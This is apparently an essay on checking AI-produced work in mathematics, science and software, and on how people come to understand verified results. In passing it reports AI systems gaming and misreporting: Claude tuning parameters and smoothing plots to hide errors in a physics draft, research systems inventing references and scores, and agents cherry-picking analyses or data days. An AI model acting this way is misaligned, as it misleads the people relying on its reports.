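3. *Does it prove that statement?* Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines is the same one. Without this step, a definition buried in the code could have changed what the theorem meant.
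4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's official kernel, con-leche and several other checkers all accepted it. They worked on an exported copy, which kept them out of reach of any harmful code in the original files.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate set of checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no errors.

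On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Its theorem statements are identical to those in the first version, so nobody had to examine them again. All six kernels that Rubinstein ran accepted it after five hours of computing. Rubinstein's computers did not allow the sandbox that normally isolates untrusted code during such a run, but Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran the check in one and got the same result.

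People had to read very little by comparison. In words, Mathlib's statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The negative even numbers are zeros that mathematicians have always excluded. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there and the statement excludes that point.

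A reader also has to be confident that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that built this part of the library. They stated the Riemann hypothesis and used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem that certain sequences, such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ..., contain infinitely many primes. Proving a known theorem is a good test of a definition, since a badly wrong definition would probably block the proof.

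Nobody needed to follow the argument to be confident in the result, though understanding it is another matter.

### What is left to check

Machines are taking over the step-by-step checking of mathematical proofs, and are starting to do so even for proofs written in prose. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had written by hand. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI reported problems in the draft within hours. People are left to check the statement, the attribution and the significance, though machines can already do some of that work.

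Qiu and colleagues tested whether six models could tell if a formal statement kept the mathematical meaning of the original, using 197 cases from real Lean projects. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 83% of the time with a simple instruction, finding 89 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly flagging 12 faithful statements. When told to compare the two versions step by step, it found 101 of 109 mismatches (it gave no usable answer on the other one) but wrongly flagged 39 faithful statements. The step-by-step check would be useful for deciding which statements a person should read first, but risky as the only check because it missed eight mismatches.

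The true accuracy is also somewhat uncertain because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, supplied the reference answers, and a person decided only the cases where its answer was uncertain. The tested model was sometimes right for the wrong reason. In one case it correctly rejected a statement while asserting a false claim about algebra.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They show that this is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop, and which no program can solve in every case. But their result is about all possible texts. Human referees cannot resolve every ambiguity either, and a machine could replace them if it were as good as they are on the papers people actually write.

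Attribution depends partly on searching the literature, which AI is good at. In the Erdős study, Gemini itself helped find some of the earlier solutions. But a failed search doesn't prove that a result is new, because an earlier paper may have used different terminology. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying its source. Tao suggests that journals could use AI to flag submissions with missing attribution or poor verification, but he doesn't believe they can do without human referees.

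Significance is harder to hand over, because Braverman's argument about choosing questions applies to judging answers too.

The checking that remains calls for different skills from refereeing, because the reader has to notice what is missing from a formal statement rather than follow an argument line by line. That requires knowing Lean's conventions, for instance that ℕ includes 0 and that dividing by 0 gives 0 instead of an error, and knowing the subject well enough to notice when a theorem is suspiciously general or suspiciously easy to prove. A careful reader also tries the statement on small numbers, looks for at least one interesting case that meets all its conditions, and checks that a known result follows from it. Trying zeros would have exposed the flaw in the Fermat example, and looking for a single bet with real winnings would have exposed the one in the FormalSLT example.

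People can do much of this work before there is a proof to check. Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof existed, and the same statement served for both the long and short versions. Writing such a statement settles what would count as an answer, which is part of posing the question. For problems that already have a carefully written formal statement, people may therefore do most of their checking of correctness when they pose the question.

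## Checking results in science and software

Lean can certify a proof because a theorem follows from axioms and definitions alone. A claim about cells or galaxies also depends on what the world is like, so no proof checker can verify or refute it. Suppose an AI system analyses a drug trial and reports that the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points. Rerunning the code would expose a mistake in the arithmetic. But if the treated patients wore a faulty cuff that read 10 points too low, the code would give the same wrong answer, and only new measurements would reveal the fault. If the treated patients were younger than the untreated ones, the comparison would be unfair even with correct code and measurements, and somebody would have to notice that.

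The Transmitter notes that experimental scientists have statistics, randomised experiments and preregistration (committing to an analysis before seeing the data) in place of formal proof. These methods limit false conclusions but don't eliminate them, and scientists often don't use them. Preregistration, for example, is still rare in neuroscience.

### An audit in biology

Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works on them for up to 12 hours. In an average run, its agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports by analysing the data or searching the literature themselves. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate.

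That leaves 21 wrong statements, or about seven per report, and a reader can't know in advance which ones they are. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature. It fell to 57.9% for statements that combined the two into an interpretation, which are often the ones a biologist most wants.

Checking everything in a 12-hour run would take far longer than the run itself. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and 2 hours to do one of the 166 data analyses in an average run. Repeating the run by hand would then take about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work. Repeating only a tenth of it would still take nearly two working weeks.

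Even a complete reanalysis would miss some errors. In one test, Kosmos received measurements from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled by activating certain neurons. It concluded, as the researchers had in then-unpublished work, that the cooled brains were saving energy by recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also concluded that the brains were not making more nucleotides from scratch. But the data showed only how much of each substance was present at one moment. Telling the two processes apart would take another experiment to measure how fast each one runs.

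Biologists can also reject a result because it is physically impossible. Makhatadze, a researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, found that tools for predicting protein structures sometimes produce such results (RPI, 2026). The tools did badly on proteins with ionizable residues, which can gain or lose a proton depending on their surroundings. One of the tools is AlphaFold, which Makhatadze says biologists treat as "the gospel of the field". A checker who trusts the tool that much may miss an impossible structure.

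### A physicist and a draft that looked finished

Theoretical physics is closer to mathematics, because much of the checking is following a derivation. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation using only text prompts. The calculation was about the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. By the third day, Claude had written a professional-looking 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

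Schwartz then read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of finding the errors. In a later plot, Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty for being too large and had smoothed the curve. The formula that all the later results depended on was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without changing it. The formula looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first and then needed hours to confirm it. Claude then fixed it after one short instruction.

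It took about a week to get the results right. Schwartz had to tell Claude which of the field's standard cross-checks to apply, but Claude then completed each in about five minutes. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but in a few places they had all missed the same terms. Shared blind spots like these make economists doubt that machines can check each other's work.

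Even with all this checking, the paper took two weeks, compared with the three to five months Schwartz would have expected without AI. This strongly supports the idea that a physicist's time moves towards checking, though it comes from one project and a model that is now a year old. Schwartz had also picked a problem he was confident he could solve alone, and a physicist who couldn't have solved it would have been less likely to find the wrong formula.

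A news article from Harvard (2026) describes a similar case, in which an internal OpenAI model ran for 12 hours and proved a formula that ChatGPT had proposed to four physicists. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper.

A derivation can be correct and still fail to address the problem it was meant to solve. The physicist Steve Hsu published a paper on quantum mechanics whose central idea came from GPT-5. The Decoder reports that Hsu had one model propose ideas and another check them for errors, from calculation slips to conceptual flaws. In *We are in the era of Science Slop*, a critic sees no reason to think the paper is wrong, but argues that its criteria have nothing to do with the problem it claims to solve. If the critic is right, several rounds of checking by models established that the mathematics was sound, but nobody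 noticed that it answered a different question.

Novelty is hard to check here too. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared literature searches by experts and by AI for eight research projects. Both produced many relevant references, but the two sets barely overlapped, so failing to find a result in one search alone would not be good evidence that it is new.

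Newer agents still make mistakes that take a specialist to spot. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on whole research projects, found subtle errors in their formulas. Agents also overlooked Rydberg decay, in which highly excited atoms lose energy, when analysing sources of error. An AI reviewer graded some of the work differently from human researchers, so its grades could not simply replace theirs.

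### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Data analysis can mislead even when it contains no mistakes. An analyst has to decide whom to include, what to measure and which other factors to adjust for, and several answers may be reasonable. To study how much these choices matter, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short paragraph with a prior belief on one side or the other, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one result.

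The results tended to support the beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two camps was 72% as large as the gap among 42 human research teams that had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration was unrelated to attitudes to welfare.

In the logs, both camps began with nearly identical results. When a simple model linked immigration to slightly lower support for welfare, an agent from the anti-immigration camp counted this as evidence. An agent from the other camp suspected that differences between countries explained the link and adjusted for them. Either step is defensible, but after ten rounds of such steps the camps' results were far apart, and each agent then tended to report a result that suited its belief.

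An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses. Miao and colleagues also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics review 40 of the analyses. Three people reviewed each one, and in 31 cases at least two of them found no major error. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a published paper provides, and did not see the 99 models that each agent had tried and left out.

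People also disagree when they analyse the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a study in which 164 finance teams tested the same six hypotheses on shared data. The differences between teams were about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. AI makes it much cheaper to exploit the freedom to choose how to analyse data, since each of Miao and colleagues' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

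Because agents can run many plausible analyses of one question cheaply, Miao and colleagues propose using them to check reported results. Their "m-value" is the share of the agents' analyses that produce a result at least as extreme as the reported one. By this measure, 13.5% of the human immigration analyses fell in the most extreme 5%, which suggests that some teams had picked unusual methods that gave striking results. However, the m-value depends on which analyses the agents select as plausible, so a tendency shared by all the agents would distort it.

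### A thousand tests on one dataset

Chance alone produces many false findings when tests are cheap. If agents test 1,000 possible effects in one public dataset and none is real, about 50 will still appear significant at the usual 5% threshold. At $1.68 each, the 1,000 analyses would cost $1,680, and agents working in parallel could finish them in a quarter of an hour. The Transmitter compares running thousands of agents on one open dataset to "industrial-scale p-hacking", where p-hacking means trying analyses until one looks significant.

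Searching for a favourable result already happens on a smaller scale in companies that run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that when staff hoped for a positive result, the company's AI agent sometimes suggested removing the days with unfavourable readings. Staff could also get results for another metric or time window in seconds, whereas analysts' time had once limited such searches. Anyone who checks 14 unrelated metrics has a better than even chance of finding at least one false effect. The company now audits finished sessions for such searches.

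The Transmitter suggests a remedy from machine-learning competitions. Researchers would explore a public dataset as freely as they liked, then confirm their findings on private data that nobody had explored. To see what this achieves, add 20 real effects to the 1,000 false ones, and suppose that a test detects a real effect 80% of the time. On average:

| | Real effects found | False findings | Share that are real |
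|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 16 | 50 | 24% |
| Confirmed on private data | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |

The second step loses a few real effects and removes nearly all the false ones, but it works only if people use the private data sparingly. If a thousand agents could keep testing new ideas on that data, it would be no more useful as a check than a public dataset, so somebody has to keep it private and limit the number of attempts.

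Confirmation of this kind also can't expose a flaw that both datasets share, such as an error from the same faulty instrument. Most readers see a paper's conclusions in words, not its exact statistical hypotheses, so somebody still has to judge whether the test supports the stated conclusion. The Transmitter expects people to make that judgment until readers trust AI more than they trust other people. It adds that AI may become more rigorous than human referees because it has time to examine all the data and code.

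### Papers written by AI systems

AI research should be easier to check than biology, because its experiments are often computer programs that anybody can rerun. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers that five autonomous research systems wrote on problems in computer systems, such as how to spread work across many processors. The auditors reran the code to see whether it gave the reported score, looked for code that cheated the scoring, searched for every reference in scholarly databases, and compared the description of each method with the program.

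Four of the systems did badly on at least one check. Up to 21% of a system's references did not exist. One system's reported scores held up in only 42% of its papers, and the code matched the described method in 20% to 80% of papers, depending on the system. The fifth system, which Meng and colleagues built to record the evidence for every claim, invented none of its 337 references, and its code matched the description in 14 of 15 papers. Meng and colleagues also designed the audit, so the comparison is not neutral, but it does show that a system can avoid most of these failures.

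All four checks compare a paper's claims with its own records. They don't assess whether the experiment was well designed or the result matters. Language models made some of the judgments.

Ordinary peer review often misses such errors because referees seldom rerun the code or look up every reference. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, reports that studies have found invented citations and other errors, probably from AI, in thousands of papers. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes four papers that an AI system called Carl wrote for a conference in 2025, with varying amounts of human help. Three of them passed review by referees who did not know who the author was. Convincing referees is a lower standard than the one Meng and colleagues applied.

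Referees are also short of time. Submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, according to *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used an AI checker to find mistakes in published papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. A referee who spent one working day on each paper would need 20 weeks to review them all.

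### Reviewing code at Anthropic

Software's automatic checks are weaker than Lean's. A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the right answer, so mistakes on other inputs can go unnoticed. Engineers therefore also read code before they accept it, but AI laboratories now produce more code than their engineers can read.

Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic. In a 2025 survey by Anthropic, its staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work. A later company report put the share of fully delegated tasks at 0 to 20%, according to tokenfeed. By October 2026 Katelyn Lesse, who leads the platform engineering team, said Claude wrote all of the team's code while engineers handled design and verification. *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes how the team moved a large program from one programming language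 to another. Engineers designed checks of whether the new version behaved as intended, and agents did much of the work of running them. A move like this is easier to check than most projects because the old program shows what the new one should do.

This is probably the closest any workplace has come to the strong form of the two-role claim, though it describes one team. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development across Anthropic, which suggests that people still lead most of it.

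Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). On those averages, they could read less than half of their agents' output even if they spent all of that time reading.

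Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the company's report never discusses whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business. If much of their output would be of little use, much of this delay doesn't matter.

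A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives the main evidence on quality. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that adopters added far more code. Engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. This is encouraging, but the measure captures only mistakes that somebody found, and the engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Anthropic also sells these agents, and outside researchers have questioned the motives behind the report and its framing.

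Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that a person's approval is substantive only when that person can inspect the evidence, request more checks and overrule the machine. Otherwise the approval is a formality, and the person may take the blame for a result they had no real control over. An engineer who approves a hundred changes in an afternoon is probably in this position.

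### Verification debt

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *Managing Verification Debt* that an unchecked idea adds nothing to the backlog known as verification debt while everybody treats it as provisional. The debt begins when somebody uses the idea to design an experiment or support another claim. It becomes harder to clear as more work depends on the idea and people forget where it came from.

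At the 79.4% accuracy rate found in the Kosmos audit, if errors are independent, there is only about an even chance that all three statements are accurate when a conclusion depends on three. A researcher might spend months on an experiment based on that conclusion before discovering that one of them is wrong.

Claims that have not been verified may still be correct, but it takes more work to find out which ones are. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) audited claims by several AI research systems and could not verify between 41.8% and 58.6% of the records from the comparison systems within a fixed budget. A language model then searched longer for evidence on 172 of these records. It found support for 113, judged that 34 had drifted from their evidence, and left 25 unresolved. The model's labels were uncertain too, since people who reviewed 20 selected records kept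 only 14 of them.

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose keeping a map of each project that links its questions, claims, assumptions, sources and tests, and records who has checked what. Before an important step, which they call a decision gate, researchers check the claims that the step depends on, or a named person explicitly accepts the risk. If a claim later fails, the map shows which other results need rechecking. AI agents could draft the map, but people would have to confirm it and decide whether to go ahead with the step.

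The scheme sensibly puts limited checking time where mistakes would do the most harm, since science would stop if researchers tried to verify everything. It is still a proposal, and it relies on people who are willing to stop at the gate and have the expertise to check the claim. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a beginner days or be beyond a researcher from another field.

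### Work at the bench

People still have to carry out most of the experiments that checking requires. Schwartz's examples are reaching into a cramped vacuum chamber to tighten a steel flange by feel, and turning knobs on an optical table to move a laser beam a fraction of a millimetre. The strong form of the two-role claim leaves this work out. Schwartz advises students who want a career in science to consider fields that depend on such hands-on work.

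Agents can help plan experiments, but *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) argues that a laboratory's physical and logistical constraints call for human judgment. It also warns that agents may invent numbers or promote models that make no physical sense.

Robots are taking over some of the handling, and self-driving labs already operate in chemistry. Long Now describes chemistry and materials science as fields where experimental feedback is relatively easy to get. Experiments on animal behaviour are much further from full automation. The Transmitter expects them to need human hands until robots become better than people at physical work, which seems many years away.

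Where robots can do the lab work, they could reduce the human time needed to check experiments as well as to run them. A robot can repeat an experiment overnight and keep an exact record of what it did. But a robot with a badly calibrated pipette will repeat the same error every time. A second laboratory with different equipment would be a better check, though people have to build, supply and repair the equipment in both.

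The Transmitter compares experimental scientists to the hand-loom weavers of the Industrial Revolution. Machines began to spin yarn in the 1760s, which ruined the spinners but gave the weavers cheap material and plenty of work for several decades, until power looms replaced them too. Biologists might have a similar boom while AI produces hypotheses faster than robots can test them. The Transmitter guesses that it might last "30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks".

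## Understanding a result after it has been checked

Mathematicians can now be sure that a result is correct long before anybody understands it, as they were with Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The claim that scientists will pose questions and check answers leaves out the work of making sense of such a proof. Many mathematicians think this is its main flaw, because they see understanding as the purpose of research.

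### What Thurston thought mathematicians produce

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston argued that what mathematicians accomplish is finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics, whereas the usual answer is that they prove theorems. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map in which neighbouring countries must differ, and their proof caused an argument. Thurston thought few of the critics doubted that it was right. They wanted a proof that a person could understand. He compared this to people who print out the first 10,000 primes on their first computer and then discover that they had no use for the list.

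Thurston also thought that people understand a single idea in many ways. He listed seven ways of thinking about a derivative, or rate of change, including the speed of a moving object, the slope of a line that touches a curve, and what you see as you magnify the curve until it looks straight. Students who learn only the rule that the derivative of xⁿ is nxⁿ⁻¹ can get every exercise right and still not notice when a derivative would help with a real problem.

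Early in his career Thurston had seen what can happen when answers come faster than understanding. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the subject and telling others to stay away. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Thurston thought interesting questions remained, and he blamed his papers, which assumed so much background that newcomers struggled to learn from them. He had also believed that people mainly wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject and prove theorems of their own.

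When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put far more work into explaining. He mailed notes to about 1,200 people every couple of months, and readers wrote back that their seminars had spent three weeks filling in the details of one passage. At a workshop in 1980, he found that some parts of his proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to analysts, while other parts were the other way round.

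Thurston's foliations story is one man's account of one field, and he had a stake in the argument. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example when they criticised speculative mathematics, so he was defending his own practice. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) describes this context, which people who quote the essay often forget. In their reply, *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had steered the discussion away from the importance of getting proofs into the written record. AI has since reversed the problem, and mathematicians now have more written and verified proofs than they can read but too little of the explaining that Thurston did in his notes and talks.

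### Tao's five stages

Tao reaches a similar view in *Mathematics in the age of AI* by starting with the simplest goal a mathematician could have and correcting it each time it fails:

1. *Solve as many open problems as possible.* Anyone who pursues only this will produce a lot of wrong proofs. Mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of them.
2. *Verify the solutions.* A verified proof may still be one that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the machine.
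3. *Communicate them clearly.* Other mathematicians may be able to read the proof and still make no use of it.
4. *Have the community digest and accept them.* The result can still remain a separate paper that only specialists know.
5. *Build them into the standard theory.* Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students.

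Digestion covers the last three stages. Tao considers the fifth stage the slowest, the most valuable, and the hardest for AI to speed up. AI companies have benefited from it too, because their models learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries reworking.

For a long time, mathematicians could focus on solving problems and still meet their other goals, because a person who solved a hard problem usually understood the solution and wanted to explain it. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A company that wants impressive solutions can now get them without the understanding that used to come with them.

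Tao expects proofs to pile up at every stage after the first. Suppose that mathematicians in a small field find 20 proofs a year, and that referees have time for 15 papers. AI then takes over the early stages one by one. These invented figures are the number of results that get through each stage in a year:

| | Found | Verified | Written up clearly | Accepted | In the standard theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
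| Before AI | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| AI finds proofs | 200 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| AI also verifies them | 200 | 200 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| AI also writes them up | 200 | 200 | 200 | 15 | 2 |

In the second row, 180 proofs a year wait to be verified. In the third, 180 verified proofs wait for a readable account, and in the last, 185 readable papers wait for referees. The last column is the same in every row. The field had a small backlog even before AI, and Tao says the same of mathematics as a whole, where referees were already struggling with more and longer papers. Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce, and Tao calls the change a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance.

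DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, attribute the shortage to limited human attention. They argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that people come to believe a theorem only after mathematicians have read, criticised, generalised and used it. They describe the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October as industrial pollution. Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the strength of computer checks, with hardly any reading, which counts against the claim about belief. The claim about attention holds up better. If a field produces 200 results a year, somebody still has to read enough of them to find the two that belong in its textbooks.

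Tao expects AI to write clearer papers, but he thinks a proof can be too well written. Human authors usually leave traces of the hard steps, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph that has plainly been rewritten several times. Readers can use these to see where to slow down, and smooth prose hides them. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes as a young man. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. This is a good reason not to polish away every difficulty, but Tao was an exceptionally persistent reader, and many readers of Thurston's formidable papers on foliations gave up.

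### How Tao digested the Jacobian counterexample

Tao's post about the Jacobian conjecture on his blog, What's new, is a good example of digestion. Ramos and colleagues, among others, had confirmed Alpöge's map on 20 July, the day he announced it, but it was not clear from the formulas why it works. By the time Tao posted the next day, other mathematicians had found a geometric explanation. Tao rewrote it to use less specialised theory and fewer "miracles", meaning coincidences with no visible reason.

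The map multiplies polynomials, sending each pair of a linear factor ax + by and a quadratic factor cx² + dxy + ey² to its product, a cubic. A counterexample must send nearby inputs to different places but some distant inputs to the same place.

The second property is easy to get, because there are usually three ways to write a cubic as a linear factor times a quadratic one. For example, x²y − y³/4 is equal to each of these:

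- y × (x² − y²/4)
- (x − y/2) × (xy + y²/2)
- (−x − y/2) × (−xy + y²/2)

These are the three points in Alpöge's counterexample, written differently. The first coordinates of his points are 0, 1 and −1, which are the coefficients of x in the three linear factors.

The first property holds as long as the linear factor and the quadratic factor have no root in common. Changing the factors slightly moves their roots slightly, so someone who sees only the product can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. There is one other way for it to fail. Doubling one factor and halving the other changes both but leaves the product the same. Tao prevents both problems with the condition

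a²e − abd + b²c = 1

The left side is 0 exactly when the factors share a root. It also doubles if the linear factor doubles and the quadratic factor halves, so only one of the rescaled pairs can meet the condition.

The conjecture concerns maps from ordinary three-dimensional space to itself, but a pair of factors has five coefficients. The condition removes one degree of freedom, and Tao removes another by requiring the coefficient of x²y in the product to be 1, which means ad + bc = 1. That leaves three, but the allowed pairs might still form a curved shape that no polynomial change of coordinates can turn into ordinary space.

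This shape does turn into ordinary space. If a isn't 0, the two equations determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is 0, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e can be anything. Each value of a therefore leaves two free numbers, as in a stack of flat sheets. Tao then shows that the sheets fit together smoothly, works out the coordinates and arrives at Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes of variable.

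Tao could have used three types of condition in place of ad + bc = 1, but only this type works. He verifies this by calculation but still has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen start from the formulas instead. They explain which combinations of variables appear but leave the coefficients as an open problem.

Before anyone had explained the counterexample, mathematicians could do little with it except quote it. Someone who has followed Tao's account can ask whether multiplying polynomials of higher degree produces more counterexamples, or why that last condition is special. Tao was neither posing a question nor checking an answer in the narrow sense, since the question was old and the answer was already certain. He did use a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations.

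Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, calls work like this a "motivated explanation" in *If math is more than proof* (2026). It may introduce a new definition only after the reader has seen the problem the definition solves, whereas a proof can begin with one. It can also start from a natural idea that is slightly wrong and then repair it, which a proof can't do because its every statement must be true. Tao's account largely follows this pattern, starting with a map between spaces of the wrong size and fixing one defect at a time. Sanderson says no software will ever check motivated explanations the way Lean checks proofs. Readers can still ask whether they see where each new idea came from, and he thinks the answer is usually close to a yes or a no.

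### Cohn's technical debt

Alpöge's map fits on a few lines, and mathematicians had explained most of it within a day. Few results from 2026 are that small. Cohn says AI systems often produce work that is cryptic, badly motivated and full of unnecessary complications, even when the ideas are new and important. He says people's work often goes through a similar stage, but they try to get past it.

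Cohn calls the result "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that get a program working now but make it harder for others to change later. This differs from verification debt, which Lean can clear by showing that a proof is correct. Making the proof usable takes further work.

Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. If the proof is valid, it would be a magnificent achievement for one person, but it has had far less impact than it should have because other mathematicians have not been able to understand the papers fully. Cohn says that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all".

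He contrasts this with the problem of finding the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, which he spent many years trying to solve. Maryna Viazovska solved it, and because Cohn could understand her solution, it gave him new questions and opened up lines of work he could contribute to. Solutions can add to the stock of good problems that Tao worries about, but they add very little if nobody understands them.

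This is why Cohn thinks people can't simply ask a machine for the answers they need. He says non-mathematicians often don't pose the mathematical question whose answer would help them most, so applied mathematics tends to need long collaborations. Bessis describes something similar within pure mathematics in *The fall of the theorem economy*. The proof and exact statement of one of his own results were straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should be true and finding the concepts that made it easy to express.

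Cohn's argument is most persuasive against the strong form of the two-role claim, because people who only asked questions and checked results would gradually lose what they need to ask questions.

### The Fields medalists' declaration

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a public protest about AI that centred on understanding. They acted a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September and explained that they had considered it too urgent for the wide consultation that went into the Leiden Declaration in June.

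The medalists argue that AI companies and mathematicians have severely misaligned goals. The companies use open problems as a benchmark, while for mathematicians "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, they say, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians would then study it through years of talks, discussions and simplifications, until students could learn it from a textbook. Companies now rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or isolate the new methods. The medalists write that the ideas "would never become fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. They still say AI could speed up genuine understanding.

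Thurston had used the same image in 2010, when he wrote that mathematics exists only in a "living community" that spreads understanding (quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, 2019).

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but was dissatisfied with the declaration. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he calls it naive to complain that large corporations have commercial goals. He also points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish, so it is odd to blame machines for being good at producing them. He thinks the medalists wasted a chance to demand reform. His criticism of the declaration is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for digestion. If anything, it helps explain why so little digestion gets done.

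### Is understanding everybody's goal?

The objection to the two-role claim has three premises: mathematicians work in order to understand, a correct answer doesn't bring understanding by itself, and people have to do the remaining work. The medalists' critics tend to dispute one of these premises and accept the other two.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, disputes that understanding is the goal for everyone. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with a story that supports the medalists. When he was about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The gaps between successive cubes start 7, 19, 37, 61, and he wanted to see why none of them is itself a cube. He noticed that the gaps between these gaps, 12, 18 and 24, go up by 6 each time. He then found by experiment that taking gaps repeatedly leads to a constant for every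 power, and that for nth powers the constant is 1 × 2 × ... × n. He never proved the theorem, but when he met these ideas at school he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

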